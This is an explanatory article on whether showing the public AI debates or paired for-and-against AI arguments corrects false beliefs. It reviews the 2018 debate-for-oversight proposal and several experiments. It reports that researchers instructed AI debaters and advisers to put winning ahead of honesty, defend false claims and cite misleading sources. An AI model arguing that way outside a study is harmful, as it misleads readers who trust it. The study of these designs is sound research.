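# Showing the public opposing AI arguments as a way to correct false beliefs

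## What does it mean to show the public opposing AI arguments?

AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a fluent case for almost any claim and an equally fluent case against it. Some researchers see this as a way to correct false beliefs, by showing people both cases and letting them judge. *Paired arguments* are two AI-written cases, one for a claim and one against it, shown together to the same reader. In an *AI debate*, each side also answers the other over several turns. The researchers hope that readers who start out wrong will end up closer to the truth than if they had read nothing or heard from only one AI. The idea grew out of research on how people could supervise very capable AI systems, and its use on readers with strong existing views is recent.

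### One claim under four designs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to judge statements about COVID-19 as true or false, before and after an exchange with AI. One statement was that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols (fine airborne droplets) less well than surgical masks do, which laboratory comparisons generally support. The claim is a useful example because a reader's *prior belief*, what they thought about the claim or its topic before seeing any AI argument, does not show whether it is true. Someone who thinks masks work may reject the claim because it sounds like an attack on masks, while someone who thinks masks are useless may accept it for an equally bad reason.

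A *single adviser* is one AI that argues for one answer. It might argue for surgical masks, on the grounds that their synthetic layers catch particles that pass through woven cotton. Or it might argue for cloth masks, on the grounds that a snug one with several layers leaks less at the edges than a loose surgical mask, which is partly true. The reader cannot tell whether the adviser is arguing for the right answer. Researchers call this design "consultancy" and usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, to match a debate in which one side is right and one is wrong.

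A *balanced answer* is one AI reply that summarises both sides without arguing for either. For example, the AI might write that surgical fabric filters better, that a close fit can make up some of the difference, and that results vary with the cloth. Paired arguments would instead present the strongest case the AI can make for filtration next to the strongest case it can make for fit, and add nothing else.

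In an AI debate, the two sides keep responding to each other. The side defending the claim can reply that fit is a separate matter from what the material blocks. The other side can reply that testing the material in a laboratory clamp doesn't show how well a mask works on a face. The reader then knows which objections have answers, and may also notice that much of the disagreement is about what "block" means.

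Transcripts that Rahman and colleagues published on other claims show how this can go with real readers. One participant was at first 75% confident that air conditioning had carried droplets containing the virus, which was correct. The adviser, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, was assigned to argue that this was false. It acknowledged an outbreak in a restaurant in Guangzhou but blamed the direction of the airflow, not the air conditioning. The participant objected that air conditioners recirculate air, got a smooth reply, and finished 100% confident in the wrong answer. An opposing debater could have asked whether the air conditioning had caused that airflow.

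But rebuttal can help either side, whether it is right or wrong. In one debate, a participant doubted that most recovered patients make antibodies. The debater defending the claim pointed out that the other side's own source had found raised antibody levels in 94% of patients, and the participant switched to the right answer. In a second debate, the claim was that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure, which the researchers' dataset marks as false. The debater defending it accused its opponent of changing the subject from how many antibodies men make to how long they last. The participant agreed and switched from the right answer to the wrong one, which they held more firmly. The researchers chose these sessions as illustrations, so they don't show the average effect of rebuttal.

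The researchers told the AI systems in these sessions to put winning ahead of complete honesty, and gave them both sound and misleading web pages to cite. A single adviser with these instructions does not represent a chatbot that tries to give the right answer well, and any comparison between one adviser and two debaters has to account for that difference.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler version of the debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote three turns for each side and was told to keep each turn within 100 words. Participants read the finished exchange, whereas those in the COVID-19 study could question the debaters. A fixed text is closer to what a newspaper or website could publish.

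### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a different problem. Developers train AI systems partly on human judgements of their output, but once a system knows more than the person judging it, that person can no longer tell a good answer from a plausible bad one. The three researchers, then at OpenAI, proposed training systems through a zero-sum game. Two AI agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the winner, and the verdict serves as the training signal for both agents.

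The proposal assumes, in the words of Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Their example from arithmetic shows why this might be so. Suppose one agent gives a false count of the prime numbers below a trillion, a total no person could check directly. The agent must also say how many of those primes lie in the lower half of the range, and if the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. The opponent only has to name that half, which the liar must then divide and defend in the same way. After about forty halvings, the dispute is over whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check.

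Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, gives a general form of this argument. A judge that can do only quick checks can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify, when it is given an answer and a single piece of supporting evidence. The same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE by watching a perfectly played debate. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP and is very probably much larger. Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy and did not suppose that people behave like the judge in the theorem.

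The mask claim also differs from the prime count because repeated halving can't reduce it to one fact that a reader can check at home. The reader has to weigh filtration tests against tests of fit, and trust that the studies exist and found what the debaters report. Irving and colleagues recognised the difficulty that many judgements combine several lines of evidence, while a debate follows one. They also worried that judges might believe what they want to hear.

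Their only formal experiment in 2018 used a machine as judge. Two agents argued over which digit an image showed, revealing one pixel at a time. With six pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when they came from a debate. Language models were still too weak to test debate in words, as Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* recounts. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) called for experiments on people. They described debate as an amplifier that would make strong judges better and might make biased ones worse, and they did not know which kind of judge most people are.

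### What changes when the reader is a member of the public

In the 2018 scheme, the judge's verdict is used to train the AI, so what the judge believes afterwards hardly matters. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate. When a publisher shows a debate to the public, the only outcome is what the reader believes.

Most of the remedies that Irving and colleagues suggested for biased judges don't help when the goal is to correct each reader's beliefs. They proposed taking a majority vote among several judges, or giving more weight to the better ones. A majority vote can keep one gullible judge from distorting a training signal, but that judge still ends up with the wrong belief. Clearer instructions and practice could also help ordinary readers, if they would put up with them.

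Nobody checks whether a reader at home reaches the right verdict. Experimenters can check verdicts because they already have the answers, and Irving and Askell pointed out that one can measure a debate's success only where somebody already knows the answer. The publisher will not learn which debates misled readers unless it asks them.

Readers can also leave whenever they like, whereas Rahman and colleagues paid their participants and required written feedback in each of three rounds. Sessions took about 11 minutes on average. For the debates, the researchers picked 51 people from an earlier group of 68, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully, and few websites have readers like that. Someone who stops after the first of two paired arguments has in effect heard from only one adviser, and if the order is random, that adviser has an even chance of being wrong.

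In the original game, AI debaters choose their own answers and may both choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would push both towards honesty. Paired arguments about a false claim, however, require an AI to defend that claim. Whether they correct people's beliefs therefore depends heavily on the *truth advantage*, which is the extra persuasive force, if any, that an argument has because its conclusion is true.

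### Which beliefs can anyone correct?

Correcting a belief requires a standard by which it is wrong, and not all contested questions have one. The debate over masks alone includes three kinds of question.

A *settled claim* is a factual claim on which the evidence and the relevant experts overwhelmingly point one way. For example, they support the claim that cloth masks filter less well than surgical masks, and they contradict another claim from the same study, that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients hospitalized with COVID-19. Someone who gets either of these wrong has made a mistake, so "correcting" is the right word for changing their belief.

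How much mask mandates reduced infections across whole populations is an *open factual claim*. It has a true answer, but informed people still disagree about it because the evidence is not conclusive. A debate about it could correct overconfidence or a mistake about what a particular study found. But it should not move everyone to one side, because nobody yet knows which side is right.

Whether a city should require masks on buses is a *value question*, meaning that people disagree about what matters as well as about the facts. Two readers could agree on every fact and still disagree about how to weigh an older passenger's safety against everyone else's freedom. Irving and Askell expected disagreements about what is good or bad to persist even among people with full knowledge and unlimited time to think. A debate might correct the facts behind such a judgement, but changing the judgement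 itself would be persuasion rather than correction.

The experimental evidence on accuracy comes almost entirely from questions with an answer key. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Quanta Magazine that earlier debate experiments used questions with clearly right and wrong answers, while many real questions are grey. Even questions with an answer key can be ambiguous. In the debate about men's antibodies, the debater on the officially correct side conceded that men may produce more at first, so the right answer depended on how one reads "have higher levels".

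The proposal has a problem because correction makes most sense for settled claims, where the opposing side has the least to offer and giving it equal space is most likely to mislead people about the evidence.

### How to tell whether it worked

The simplest measure is *accuracy*, the share of readers who judge a claim correctly, compared before and after they see the arguments. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with an AI debate and did not improve with a single adviser.

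*Calibration* is how well people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Of all the judgements that people make with 80% confidence, about 80% should turn out correct. Researchers often use the Brier score here. It takes the stated confidence as a number between 0 and 1, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, squares the result, and averages over all the judgements. Lower is better:

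- 90% confident and right: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- 90% confident and wrong: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

Someone who always reports 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the outcomes. In the COVID-19 study, the score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with a single adviser, so participants began slightly worse than if they had all reported 50%. The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, since a person who reports 50% for every question in an evenly split set is perfectly calibrated and still scores 0.25. The confidence scale also ran from 0 to 100, which people may not read as a probability. One participant answered "true" with a confidence of 20, which, taken literally, means that person thought the claim was probably false.

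*Perceived consensus* is how much a person believes experts agree. Someone can hold an accurate belief and still misjudge this agreement. A reader might finish the mask debate with the right answer but also with a new impression that scientists are evenly split on it, which could matter more the next time the subject comes up.

*Persistence* is whether the change lasts. That change may be a corrected belief or an ability to judge new claims without help, and a person can gain one without the other. For example, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with AI lowered belief in false claims but built no lasting skill at telling true from false.

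### The case for and the case against

The case for showing the public opposing AI arguments is that an opponent can point out errors a reader would miss. When only one AI is arguing, no opponent challenges it if it is mistaken or if somebody has set it up to mislead. With two sides, readers need not trust either, and people who would reject an AI's verdict may be willing to hear its arguments. If this is right, debate should improve accuracy and calibration both among people who began with false beliefs and among those who only needed reassurance.

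One objection is that only one side of a settled claim has a good case, and an AI skilled enough to make the other side sound convincing may do harm by arguing for it. Presenting the false side may also be unnecessary. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that conversations with a single AI substantially reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect shrank substantially only when researchers told the AI to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. If the facts produce most of this effect, one AI that states them accurately should correct as many people as a debate does, without presenting the false side. On this view, paired arguments will lower perceived consensus on settled claims, and any advantage they have shown over a single adviser will largely disappear once the adviser is no longer wrong half the time.

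## Do people judge contested claims more accurately after reading an AI debate?

People probably do judge contested claims more accurately after reading an AI debate, but the gain is modest. In the two experiments that test this most directly, people judged about seven to ten more claims in every hundred correctly after the debate than before, but still got three or four in ten wrong. The samples were small, and one of the headline results is weaker than it looks.

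### Questioning two debaters about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 Americans with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 topics such as the origin of the virus, vaccines and masks. In each session, a participant judged one claim, rated their confidence, spent three rounds with GPT-4o and then judged the claim again. GPT-4o played both debaters in 448 sessions and a single adviser in another 448.

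Participants were right 63.2% of the time before the debates and 70.1% afterwards, a net gain of about 31 correct answers out of 448 judgements. With a single adviser, their accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%, a net loss of about six correct answers.

The comparison between the two designs is weaker than one would expect from 896 sessions. Each person judged several claims, so one easily swayed person affects several results. The researchers also favoured thoughtful participants when choosing people for the debates, so part of the ten-point gap at the end comes from comparing one set of readers with a more careful subset of them. Both sets started within two points of each other, so the careful readers don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19. But they may well have been better at following an argument, and they had practice at the task.

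The single adviser looks worse on the confidence figures than on the accuracy figures. The final Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.231 with a debate and 0.335 with an adviser. Someone who is right 60% of the time and always reports the same confidence would score 0.335 by reporting about 91%. By the same calculation, the scores before the adviser correspond to about 78% confidence, so people became much more confident after using the adviser but no more accurate.

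For the debates, the equivalent confidence rose only from about 83% to 85%, while accuracy rose by seven points. This comparison is rough because real participants varied their confidence from claim to claim, but it suggests that debate improved the score by making people right more often and did little to make them more cautious. They remained much more confident than their accuracy justified.

Most of what participants read was about evidence, and emotional appeals were rare. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models rate the transcripts. In both sets of ratings, debaters pointed to conflicting evidence on about 67% of claims, compared with 43% to 56% for single advisers. The evidence was not necessarily good, because the AI systems' sources included misleading web pages.

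### Mainstream and sceptical readers

On COVID-19 claims, mainstream participants ended up 15.2 percentage points more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points. These figures compare final scores, so they depend as much on the adviser's effect on accuracy as on the debate's, and they don't measure how much each group learned from a debate.

Among mainstream participants, the adviser seems to have done more damage than the debate. The rate of *harmful reversals*, where a judgement starts out right and ends up wrong, was 22.9% with an adviser and 8.6% with a debate.

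Rahman and colleagues also fitted statistical models that allowed for other differences between people, such as their experience with AI. With an adviser, a mainstream participant's odds of being right were 0.70 times a sceptic's, so if sceptics were right 64% of the time, mainstream participants would be right about 55% of the time. With a debate, the ratio was 1.10, so the groups were nearly level. None of these results was statistically significant. A p value is the probability of a result at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. It was 0.11 for the adviser, 0.66 for the debate and 0.13 for the difference between the two ratios.

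The researchers suggest that debate may particularly benefit mainstream readers by exposing them to competing evidence. Another explanation that fits the same results is that mainstream readers were more willing to accept a lone adviser's wrong answer, and debate kept them from doing so. How much an adviser misleads people depends on how often it argues for the wrong answer, which the experimenters control.

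Sceptics matter most for correcting false beliefs, and their 4.7-point advantage was not statistically significant. If about half the sessions involved sceptics, that advantage amounts to about 11 judgements in 224, and a sample of this size can't distinguish a small benefit from none. Sceptics did about as well as everyone else after a debate, which is mildly encouraging because they might have simply sided with whichever debater agreed with them.

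In the first version of the study, which covered only COVID-19, debate had an overall advantage of ten points over the adviser. The published version adds claims about climate change and reports an advantage of 4% to 10% across the two subjects, so the climate advantage was presumably close to four points. Effects often shrink when researchers test them on new material, and debate still had an advantage here. But four points is not much, given that the adviser was instructed to put winning first.

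### Reading a finished debate on an unfamiliar subject

Carro and colleagues avoided some of these problems. Each of their 507 participants was in only one condition and saw only one debate or adviser, so nobody could practise on earlier claims. The researchers wrote claims about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. One subject was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells.

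The researchers first asked each participant for a general belief about the subject, and arranged the groups so that roughly half the people in each began with a false one. For example, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also believe that US policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research into them. In fact the policy restricted a market that already existed. The participant chose between these two statements about the policy, read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again. The debater on the false side had to stay consistent with the false general belief, so it could not move towards its opponent's position and leave the reader with two versions of the same answer.

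Five groups took part. Their sizes, shown below, are inferred from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report. For the two groups that went on to a discussion, the last column gives accuracy after the debate but before the discussion.

| What participants did | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate and judged the same claim again | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| The same, then discussed it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
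| The same, then discussed it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Read a debate and judged a related claim | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned a single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The researchers lead with the result in the first row, a rise with a p value of 0.028 after they corrected for the number of tests. As in the COVID-19 sessions, the adviser raised people's confidence without making them more accurate.

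### Could guessing explain the gain?

The headline group's starting accuracy of 41.3% (38 of 92 people) is oddly low. When half the readers hold a false general belief and half a true one, about half should pick the right statement, and the other four groups did start between 50% and 52%. Chance may explain some of the gap, since people who know little about a subject are partly guessing.

If the debate had only confused these 92 people and they had then guessed at random, about 46 would have been right, raising accuracy from 41.3% to 50%. In fact 53 were right, so confusion alone could produce about half of the reported gain. A score of 53 out of 92 is also not clearly better than guessing, because chance alone gives a result at least that far from half about 18% of the time. The published p value does not rule out guessing, because it comes from a test of whether more people moved from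 wrong to right than from right to wrong. A group that starts below 50% and then guesses would tend to pass that test too.

The headline result alone therefore doesn't show that people can pick out the true side of a debate. The rest of the table provides better evidence. Members of the two discussion groups also read a debate and judged the same claim again before they talked to anybody, so their judgments can be included. Of the 324 people in the three groups, 157 (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right afterwards. Because this larger group began close to 50%, guessing would have raised its accuracy by only a point or two. Guessing would produce a result as far from half as 190 out of 324 only about twice in a thousand tries.

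Pooling the groups answers the objection about guessing reasonably well, although pooling after the fact is not ideal and the calculation treats readers as independent even though they all read about the same ten subjects. Pooling also lowers the estimate. The three gains were about 16, 11 and 4 points, so a figure near ten is more believable than the headline 16.

The comparison with the single adviser is uncertain. The headline group of 92 readers finished about nine points ahead of the 80 people in the adviser group, but samples this small would produce a gap of that size by chance roughly one time in four. Using all 324 readers instead helps, but the adviser group is still too small to resolve the uncertainty. The designs also differ, because participants questioned the adviser themselves but only read the debates.

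The answer key may also contain errors, because the researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves and no specialists in the ten fields checked them. A few mislabeled or ambiguous statements would make readers seem less accurate than they are, and would probably obscure a real effect more often than create a false one.

### Related claims

A debate about one claim would be more useful if it also helped people judge other claims on the same subject. To test whether it does, Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate on one claim and then answer a question about another. For example, after reading a debate about US policy in the 1970s, a participant was asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Anyone who had learned that supersonic aircraft were once in commercial service should answer correctly.

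Of these readers, 58.4% chose correctly (confidence interval 49% to 67%), which does not differ reliably from the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers note that this is almost the same as the 57.6% for people who judged the claim they had read about, and they take the similarity as a sign that the benefit carries over. They may be right, but the confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the data would also fit a benefit that mostly disappears when the question changes. This matters to publishers because somebody who holds one false belief about vaccines usually holds several, and reading a separate debate about each would take a lot of patience.

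### Confident readers and group votes

Readers who were very confident after a debate were right more often. Of the 28% of readers in this analysis who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right, compared with about 56% of the rest. Most readers therefore did little better than guessing after the debate, and the minority who were fairly well informed were still overconfident.

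The largest gain that Carro and colleagues report comes from confidence-weighted voting. They sorted people who had judged debates separately into small groups, and took the statement with the most total confidence as each group's answer. Accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards, when 47 of the 72 groups were correct, which is better than chance (p of about 0.01). With ordinary majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

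Most of this gain of nearly 20 points follows from the arithmetic of voting, so it doesn't show that the debates helped twice as much. The groups averaged about three people. If three people each have a 61% chance of being right and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority is right about 66% of the time. If each has a 47.5% chance, the majority is right about 46% of the time. Voting exaggerates whichever way the average reader leans, so it widened the gap between the readers' slight lean towards the wrong answer before the debates and their moderate lean towards the right one afterwards. A group vote could be useful to someone who needs a single verdict, which was the purpose of the original proposal for AI debate, but it doesn't help a reader who has the wrong answer and never hears the result.

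Discussing the debate did not measurably improve accuracy. When groups of two to four people talked with a neutral coordinator for 3 to 10 minutes, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When participants instead discussed the debate with two AI models, one on each side, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change well within the range of chance.

### Earlier experiments

Earlier experiments with human judges mostly used reading tests, and their results were mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave judges one or two turns of argument about a long text that they could skim, and the arguments did not help. Michael and colleagues (2023) showed the text only to the debaters, who were people. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% of the time with a single adviser. Khan and colleagues (2024) gave AI debaters the same private access, and human judges were right 88% of the time. Kenton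 and colleagues (2024) used AI judges and found that debate had no consistent advantage over answering directly when judges and debaters had the same information. According to Carro and colleagues, debate in these studies helped mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

That pattern is a problem for anyone who hopes to use debate to correct beliefs about public controversies. In a reading test, both sides accept the hidden text as the authority, so one well-chosen quotation can settle the question. No such text exists for the origin of a virus, and readers have usually seen the main arguments already. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works better when it supplies missing facts than when it has to change an existing belief. This is their explanation for why their AI judges did not benefit from debate as those tested by Khan and colleagues had. If the same holds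 for people, debate should improve accuracy more on mirror life than on vaccines. The gains of about ten points on unfamiliar science and seven on COVID-19 fit this prediction, but the two experiments differed in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence.

### From paid participants to the public

The participants in these experiments were better readers than a website's visitors can be counted on to be. Carro and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research, and accepted only native English speakers with an approval rate of at least 95% for their previous work there. Even so, they kept the debates to about 600 words each to hold attention. A debate on a subject with a large and contradictory literature would have to leave out most of it, or run longer and lose readers.

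Participants in both experiments also had to choose an answer and say how confident they were before they saw any argument, and they read the arguments knowing which question they had to answer. That probably makes people read more carefully than they would at home. Neither experiment had a comparison group that reconsidered the claim without AI. The single-adviser groups show that answering twice does not always raise accuracy, but those advisers often argued for the wrong answer, which could have hidden a small gain from reconsidering the claim.

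The experimenters also chose the debate topics. At home, people would mostly open debates on questions they already care about, which are often the ones they feel surest about. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, participants with low initial confidence gained about four points more than those with high confidence. The difference was not significant, but if it is real, the people most likely to seek out a debate would benefit less from it.

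The evidence so far is discouraging for publishers who want to test debates on simulated readers first. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o take on each participant's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19 and judge the same claims. These imitations were more accurate than the people, at up to 78.5% after a debate, but they gave the same answer as the person they were imitating only 66% of the time. Two judges who are right 78% and 70% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would agree about 61% of the time. The imitations were therefore little help in predicting which debates would mislead which readers. In the other experiment, debates that helped people did not help Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, whose accuracy without any assigned belief fell from 85% to 79%.

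The most important difference between the participants and the public could be how many people are right to begin with. Both experiments deliberately recruited many people with doubtful or false beliefs, and participants' average accuracy started between 41% and 63%. On many settled claims, more of the public is already right, so a debate can correct fewer people and mislead more. Suppose a debate moves one in three mistaken readers to the right answer and one in eleven correct readers to the wrong one. Accuracy would rise from 63% to about 70%, much as in the COVID-19 debates, but a population that started at 90% would fall to about 85%. The break-even point is an initial accuracy of just under 79%. People who are right about a settled claim may hold on to their answer more firmly than the participants did, which would raise that figure. Neither experiment measured this, because neither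 drew a representative sample of the public.

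## Is a debate better than one AI that states what the evidence shows?

A debate is probably no better than a single AI that states what the evidence shows, as long as that AI is right as often as current chatbots are about well-known false claims. The experiments that favour debate compare it with a single adviser that argues for the wrong answer about half the time, which no newspaper or health agency would knowingly offer its readers. The same data suggest that readers do better with a single adviser once it is right more than about 70% of the time. The best argument for debate is that it limits the damage when the adviser is wrong.

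### Why the experiments use a bad adviser

AI debate was originally meant for training AI systems that nobody can assume are right, so an adviser that is wrong half the time suits that purpose. Carro and colleagues describe their adviser as a simulation of training on human ratings. The design tests whether people can tell good advice from bad when they have no other reason to trust the advice.

A publisher instead chooses between showing readers a debate and showing them the answer the AI gives when nobody assigns it a side, which should be right more often than a coin toss. Neither Carro and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues gave human participants an AI that could pick its own answer, so neither experiment directly compares these two options.

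### How reliable does the adviser have to be?

Rahman and colleagues published separate results for sessions where the adviser was right and where it was wrong. These results could be used to estimate how readers would do with a more reliable adviser, although the researchers did not do so themselves. The table pools their figures for the COVID-19 claims and shows how often people ended up with the right answer.

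| Reader's answer beforehand | Adviser was right | Debate | Adviser was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 85% | 49% |
| Wrong | 75% | 45% | 19% |
| All sessions | 84% | 70% | 37% |

The bottom row covers 218 sessions with a right adviser, 448 debates and 230 sessions with a wrong adviser. If p is the probability that the adviser is right, readers should end up right 84p + 37(1 − p) percent of the time. The adviser and the debate are level when

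84p + 37(1 − p) = 70

which gives 47p = 33, or p of about 0.70. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, readers would reach about 79%, nine points better than with a debate.

The other two rows matter more for correcting false beliefs. To match a debate, the adviser needs to be right only about 47% of the time among readers who began with the wrong answer, but about 88% of the time among those who began with the right one. Even the adviser in the experiment, which was wrong half the time, corrected 46% of the mistaken judgements, against 45% for debate. Almost all of debate's advantage came from readers who were already right and whom a wrong adviser would have talked out of their answer. Protecting correct answers is useful, but people usually propose debate as a way to correct false beliefs.

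The 70% threshold is a rough estimate. Treating every session as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 83%, and the true range is wider because each participant judged several claims. The threshold was about 74% for mainstream readers and 63% for sceptics. The debate readers were also a more carefully chosen group and started about two points ahead. Comparing how much each group improved, instead of where it finished, lowers the threshold to about 67%. Because the experiment wasn't designed to test this question, the calculation is better evidence that the threshold is well above 50% and well below 100% than it is of the exact number.

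Two features of the experiment could shift the threshold in ways that are hard to predict. GPT-4o argued for whichever side the researchers assigned, which was often not the answer it would have given if asked. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. If that result holds for human readers as well as for the AI judge in that experiment, a chatbot that is honestly mistaken could mislead people more than the 37% figure suggests. Outside the experiment, readers would also learn to trust an adviser with a good record, so they would follow it more often when it was right and be less likely to notice when it was wrong. If the adviser is right nine times in ten, the benefit should outweigh the harm on average.

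### How often are current chatbots right?

Several organisations tested chatbots on contested political claims in 2026. Their results look contradictory, mainly because they counted different things as failures.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used recent stories that few fact-checkers had covered for long, which made the test hard. In July, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them. Half the questions asked neutrally whether a story was true, and the other half assumed it was. For example, one asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

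An answer passed only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately at some point and reached the right conclusion. NPR counted mixed answers as failures. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false report about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to a magazine that never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. By the calculation above, an adviser that is right 75% of the time would bring readers to about 72% accuracy, which is too close to debate's 70% to favour either method.

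Chatbots do better on older claims that many journalists have already checked. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six chatbots 300 leading questions in English, all based on false or misleading claims about US elections. The chatbots refuted the claim in 91% of cases and affirmed it in 1%. Most of the other answers took no clear position. An adviser that is right 91% of the time would bring readers to about 80% accuracy. But the chatbots did worse on vaguer claims with less coverage, and five of the six failed to refute one about "ballot harvesting" (the collection of other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

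Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that 90% of four chatbots' answers about the US midterm elections were flawed. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, failed an answer if it contained a single factual error, leaned towards one political side or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many answers gave the wrong verdict, because a factual error can be minor. Forum AI's examples of errors on financial topics include a stock price off by a few dollars and a market date off by a day. The graders were AI models, which matched the consensus of Forum AI's human experts 86% of the time.

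An AI that correctly disputes a false claim can easily get a detail wrong. In Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, discusses a test of chatbots on election conspiracy theories. Every chatbot disputed every theory, even when the testers kept pushing, but one in three responses had a factual error. Norden worries that such errors could undermine the correction, since a suspicious reader who finds one has a reason to dismiss the rest.

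The break-even calculation depends only on how often a chatbot's verdict is right. Current chatbots are slightly above the threshold on fresh propaganda and well above it on familiar falsehoods. This is a recent change. The Decoder reported that in August 2025 the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of NewsGuard's tests, so they were right at most 65% of the time.

These tests probably overstate the chatbots' accuracy, because the claims were false or misleading and a chatbot that disputed everything would have had a perfect score. The COVID-19 claims included true statements that sound wrong to many people, and a publisher would need to know how often its chatbot rejects those. The share of answers with an error also depended heavily on the model, ranging from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok in Forum AI's full set of questions.

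### What happens when people ask an ordinary chatbot?

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested whether using a chatbot makes people's beliefs more accurate. Each of 1,147 people in the UK researched two of four political topics, using either a chatbot or a search engine. The chatbots had no instructions to defend a wrong answer. Research increased people's belief in true statements and reduced their belief in false ones by almost the same amount in both groups, and the chatbot users finished 6% to 10% sooner.

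The trial by Luettgau and colleagues shows that a single AI can improve people's beliefs about politically charged topics, including COVID-19, when it answers normally. By contrast, the adviser in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues made people slightly less accurate overall. Luettgau and colleagues did not test a debate, so their trial can't show which design is better.

In a follow-up trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for a randomly chosen view or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people believed afterwards, so a slanted adviser doesn't always do as much damage as it did in the COVID-19 sessions. The UK participants were researching a topic rather than judging one claim the AI was promoting, which may have left them freer to ignore the slant.

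### Paired arguments in fact-checking

An older experiment did compare paired arguments with a single AI that chose its own answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge claims that players of a game had written from Wikipedia facts to fool one another. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw either an explanation from ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), the same model's arguments for and against the claim, ten relevant Wikipedia passages, or both the passages and the explanation.

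ChatGPT's own verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The researchers then split people's accuracy according to whether that verdict was right:

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paired arguments | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was right, people were 14 points less accurate with paired arguments than with the single explanation. When it was wrong, they were 21 points more accurate. The two methods would be equally accurate overall if ChatGPT were right 60% of the time, since 14 × 0.6 = 21 × 0.4. It was right 78% of the time, so the single explanation did better overall, with 74% accuracy against roughly 69% for paired arguments.

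This threshold is lower than the one from the COVID-19 sessions. It is also more realistic in one way, because the COVID-19 calculation assumes that debate works equally well however reliable the AI is. The claims that ChatGPT got wrong were also harder for people who had no help, and people who read paired arguments did worse on them too. In practice, an opposing AI is likely to have trouble with the same questions that a single AI adviser gets wrong.

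In a full debate, however, where each side can reply, a debater might have caught some of the errors in these paired arguments. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. The argument for the claim contained made-up support for third place, while the argument against it gave his correct rank, fifth. Both cited Wikipedia, and some readers believed the wrong one. A debater who could reply could have quoted the Wikipedia passage.

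In other cases GPT-3.5 revealed the answer by failing to argue for its assigned side. About 27% of the reasons people wrote down were that both arguments supported the same answer. A newer model that sticks to its assigned side would remove that clue, so paired arguments might now work less well than in 2023.

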